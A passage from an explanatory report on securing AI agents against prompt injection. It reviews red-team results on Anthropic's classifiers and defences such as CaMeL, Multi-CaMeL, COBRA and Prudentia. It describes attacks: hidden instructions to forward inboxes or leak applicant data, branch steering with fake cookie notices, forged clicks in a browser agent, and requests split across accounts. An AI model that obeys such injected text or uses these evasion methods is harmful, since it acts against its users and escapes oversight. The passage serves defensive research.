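Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. At that rate, 10 million exchanges would produce 5,000 refusals, most of them probably false alarms if real attacks are as rare as in the shopping example. The original system had refused 0.38% of traffic, according to its developers.

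The savings in computing are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. If it had been as vulnerable as the system in the first row, they would have found at most one about 12% of the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between versions. Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail, whereas four attacks had done so with the system in the first row. Experts outside the paid programme found such attacks on the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

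These results are more encouraging than those for Gemini's probes, partly because the people testing the system could revise their attacks. The two tests covered different subjects, so they can't show which system is better. But Anthropic's system has an advantage because it reads the answer as well as the question, so an attacker has to disguise both. Disguises can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that attackers used lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%.

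### Signals from agents' behaviour

A hijacked agent usually does harm by calling tools, such as a mailbox or payment service. Detectors can look for attacks in the record of these calls, but they face a further shift whenever the agent receives new tools. Abbasi and colleagues found that the detectors that had done best became the worst when training covered fewer than about half of the tools. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this, but it didn't help detectors transfer to a new setting. Those trained on one set of simulated agents did no better than chance on the AgentDojo benchmark.

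AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set, and it ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 93% of the time. But its standard rule for raising alerts was too sensitive. When an open model made the judgments, fewer than one alert in ten would have been real if 2% of sessions contained attacks.

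Agents that deal with the same partners repeatedly can also watch for changes in a partner's behaviour. One method, CUSUM, adds up small departures from the usual pattern. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which a seller's opening price in negotiation t exceeds its usual average. The buyer's system keeps a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − ½),

and raises an alarm when the total passes 5. If prices vary independently and follow a bell curve, an unchanged seller triggers a false alarm about once in 900 negotiations. A seller who raises prices by one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about ten negotiations on average. One who raises them by a quarter of a standard deviation can continue for about 140, so a patient rival can gain a good deal before anyone notices.

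An alarm doesn't show whether the seller has become hostile, had its costs rise or switched to a new model. Such model changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored hundreds of commercial API endpoints for language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to the first token of an answer. It detected dozens of unexplained changes. A seller's agent would rarely provide these probabilities, so a buyer would usually have to look for changes in its offers and messages. If the seller is hostile from the first negotiation, the buyer has no normal behaviour to compare with.

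The search for an attack may be easier to detect than the attack itself. A seller who has to send a million messages to find one that works will probably send many similar ones. But if the seller spreads them over 1,000 accounts, each account's record will contain only 1,000 messages. Attackers can also divide a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that this tactic works well, and that defences that keep track of earlier requests are a promising response.

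Remembering earlier requests is harder when nothing links the accounts that sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares defences for this case. One looks up similar earlier requests from any account and reuses the decisions made on them. Another groups similar requests and sends suspicious groups to a model to judge. A third judges each request alongside a running summary of earlier ones. For the shopping company, grouping would still cause false alarms by catching honest sellers who use the same template. Accounts that appear unconnected may also belong to one attacker, like the fictitious auditors on Microsoft's platform.

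A short search, like many of the successful ones in Nasr and colleagues' study, may leave too few messages to form a noticeable group. A seller who practises on a private copy of the agent leaves no record until they send the finished attack.

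## How can damage be limited when the inputs cannot be predicted?

Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do, whatever it reads. A bank that caps cash withdrawals at $500 a day doesn't need to predict how a thief will get a card. In the notation used earlier, such a cap keeps R(f, Q) below a known bound for every Q, including the Q(f) of an attacker who has studied the agent. The bound covers only the losses that the cap restricts, and tighter restrictions usually make the agent less useful.

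### Rules in ordinary code

Suppose that ordinary code, outside the language model, stops the seller in Huang and colleagues' coffee negotiation from accepting less than the $4 that each of its ten beans is worth to it. If the seller sells n beans at price p, its cash and remaining beans are worth

4(10 − n) + pn = 40 + n(p − 4).

This is never less than the original $40 when p is at least 4. The guarantee holds for arguments nobody has thought of yet, because the code reads only the price and the number of beans.

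The rule doesn't prevent a poor deal for the seller. At $4.10 a bean, a buyer with $30 can buy seven. The seller gains 70 cents, while the buyer, who values each bean at $8, gains $27.30. A floor of $5 would block that sale, but it would also block every other deal between $4 and $5, each of which is better for the seller than no sale.

The rule also depends on $4 being the right floor. Suppose another customer would pay $7. A buyer who convinces the agent that demand has collapsed can get the beans for $4.10, and the seller loses out on $2.90 a bean without breaking the rule. If the agent can lower its own floor after reading market news, a false report could lead it to sell below $4. The owner should set the floor, using information the buyer can't alter. The code must also check the whole deal, since $4 a bean with a $2 refund is a price of $2.

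Spending caps limit the harm from repeated mistakes. The shopping agent that overpays by $100 whenever it reads one seller's message would lose $100 million if the seller sent that message a million times. If code caps spending at $500 a day and the owner reviews the account weekly, the seller can take at most $3,500 before the review. A seller can still use up the cap and stop the agent from buying anything else. Microsoft Research describes a similar effect on its agent platform, where the relay message used up tool budgets that agents may have needed for other work.

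Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that compares prices doesn't need permission to pay. Google's restricted agent could run any command on its machine, which was far more power than its job required.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A price rule works because code can detect a bad price. Bad emails are harder to detect, because the same message may be right or wrong depending on where its address and contents came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that tracks where such data came from.

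It builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. A privileged model makes the plan and never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

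1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an answer, which must have the form of an email address.
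4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the rule for outgoing mail. It sends the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the user.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's whole inbox to an attacker. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the quarantined model can't add one. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan.

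The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL catches the substitution at the fifth step, unless the false address belongs to someone else the user trusts.

In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026), the labels record both where a value came from and who may read it. A value derived from several others takes the strictest combination of their labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) defines the permitted readers of a derived value as the intersection of its sources' permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Bob and Carol.

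### What the separation stops and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without the rules that use labels. They counted attacks only in the runs that finished.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, separation only | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, separation and label rules | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
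| MiMo-v2.5, separation only | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, separation and label rules | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separation alone stopped almost every attack. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never use. Two of the five successful attacks occurred in a task where the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a step for every available tool, so text in the file could trigger any of them.

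The label rules stopped the remaining attacks but cut completed tasks by almost half. This looks like a bad trade partly because the benchmark's attacks are static, and the typical one just tells the agent to do something else. An attacker who knew about the separation would try to corrupt an address or an amount, which separation alone can't prevent. Kolluri and colleagues report smaller losses, of up to 30%, across AgentDojo as a whole, and note that such defences also use more tokens.

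Garby and colleagues recovered much of the lost usefulness with their own agent, Randori. Before reading anything untrusted, Randori can declare in its plan that it will trust a particular file. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the tasks with its label rules always on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

Both successful attacks involved the same request, to pay a bill as a file instructed, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had asked the agent to follow the file, a label rule can only allow all such payments or block them all. CaMeL's developers exclude the same case from the threats their system covers. CaMeL guarantees only what its rules specify, and Willison worries that ordinary users can't be expected to write and maintain good ones.

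### Faults in the labels

A guarantee also depends on correct software, and Garby and colleagues found several faults in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one, a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the removal step never runs, so the interpreter never labels the mark as secret. The program can then send the mark to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high.

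Another fault is that CaMeL retries after a rule blocks a program. Whether the rule blocks it can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal a little more about that secret. These faults are hard to exploit from outside, because an attacker who can't write the program has to rely on it happening to contain such a step.

Garby and colleagues built a language in which labels can't leak in these ways, and proved this with the proof checker Lean. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while running. Under this theorem, changing an input that an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

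CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each action only when the program reaches it. Suppose a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might analyse an alert at length before a rule blocks the disconnection for lack of approval. CaMeLoT first maps every path the program could take and checks that approval comes before disconnection on every path. If a path fails, the privileged model receives it and can repair the plan before any tool runs. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

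### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent coordinated the work, another searched a database and the third sent messages. All three used CaMeL without label rules.

The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. It did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent then wrote a program that included the outsider's email.

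The researchers' remedy, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. If an instruction to another agent contains material from a tool, the interpreter rejects it. The table shows attack success rates in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per entry.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
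| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These attacks were also static, and GPT-5.5 resisted them all without help, so the table can't show how much Multi-CaMeL would help it against a better attacker. The argument that tool output can't enter an instruction is stronger evidence for Multi-CaMeL. It depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency, and Multi-CaMeL has the same fault as CaMeL with steps that never run.

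On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent returned data for the wrong dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

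### False facts that choose the path

An agent that operates a computer can't know in advance what will appear on the screen, so its plan needs branches for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without CaMeL's restriction.

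Branches in a plan allow a new kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Suppose the plan tells the agent to close any cookie notice it finds. An attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement, so that the agent's click opens the attacker's website. This works without the attacker adding any instructions or the agent departing from its plan.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, and it succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent with two separated models. Their defence, COBRA, applies least privilege to each branch by fixing which sites, tools and values it may use before the agent sees the screen. COBRA then checks outgoing web requests instead of clicks, because the same click might open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer. It also stops if anyone has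 changed a tool's description since the user approved it.

None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which was 97% as useful as the agent with two separated models. When the researchers switched off the protection that each attack targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that the limits stopped the attacks, although the same team designed the attacks and assumed that attackers couldn't see the plan.

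False facts can still mislead an agent that stays within its limits. If a user lets the agent choose between two kettles, a fake review can lead the agent to buy the worse one without breaking any rule. COBRA would prevent the agent from buying from an unapproved shop or paying an unapproved account.

### Asking before acting

Many agents ask the user to approve irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions. Users who get too many requests may approve them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels can reduce this problem, because the agent needs approval only when it can't establish that an action follows the rules. They compared four agents on AgentDojo using OpenAI's o3-mini. One was FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides untrusted text from the planning model until the model requests it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow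 Control*).

| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks when labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which plans around the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

The results also partly answer the complaint that strict defences make agents less useful. Earlier comparisons let the undefended agent act freely but gave the protected agent no chance to ask for approval. When both kinds of agent can ask, the first three agents in the table complete similar shares of tasks, and those with labels interrupt the user less.

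Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once. This saves effort, but one careless approval then covers everything in the email. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would reject harmful requests, so their results don't show whether people read ten requests more carefully than fifty.

Approval also has to come from the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, didn't check whether the click that started a built-in task came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click and make the agent read the user's email. The danger was greater for users who had set the agent to act without asking.

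### Identity, forwarding and reputation

Agents with different owners can't rely on one interpreter to label everything they exchange. Platforms can instead verify identities, limit forwarding and keep reputation scores, but the evidence for these measures comes mostly from attacks that succeeded without them.

If Microsoft's platform had linked every account to a verified owner, the victims of the fictitious audit might have seen that the three auditors weren't independent. But a verified account can still pass on someone else's instructions, as the public agent's trusted account could at Google.

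A forwarding limit caps how far a message can spread. If each agent can send it to k others and the message can travel at most h steps, it reaches no more than k + k² + … + kʰ agents. When k is 2 and h is 3, the maximum is 14 agents, even if all of them comply. Microsoft's relay message stopped only when agents reached their action limits, which is direct evidence that a hard limit can end such a chain.

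Counting steps is harder when agents rewrite messages. A filter that looked for copies of the attacker's message would have missed the questionnaire that extracted medical details on Microsoft's platform. To count steps, a platform would need to record which incoming message led to each outgoing one. Microsoft Research recommends such records, along with forwarding limits and checks that accounts are independent, but doesn't report testing them.

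Microsoft's platform had a reputation system that denied some tools to agents with low scores. It didn't prevent the false accusation, which the attacker spread through another agent with a good reputation. An innocent agent could even lose tools because of a successful smear. Schroeder de Witt points out that cryptographers have long had methods for coordinating groups in which some members lie, but that nobody knows how much these methods would reduce the performance of agents that communicate in ordinary language.

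### Which tasks suit strict separation?

Strict separation works best when the user's request already determines what to do, as when the user asks the agent to pay a named person a stated amount or post a comment the user has written. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on browser tasks of this kind, in which the agent commented on or upvoted a post. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks and never had to ask the user for approval.

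Separation can also work when the agent needs one fact from an untrusted source, such as an address or a date. The quarantined model can extract the fact, and code can check its format and whether the action is allowed. The fact may still be false, so this suits tasks where the user can check it or easily correct a mistake.

This approach works less well when untrusted text determines the next step, as when a user asks an agent to work through a list of jobs in an email. Some developers may decide not to support such tasks. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes 11 researchers who propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks and consider the loss of usefulness worthwhile.

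A negotiating agent must judge untrusted text throughout, because it can't bargain if it ignores the other side's messages. Its owner can still set the price floor, the spending cap and the list of goods for sale in code that the agent can't change, and let it bargain within those limits.
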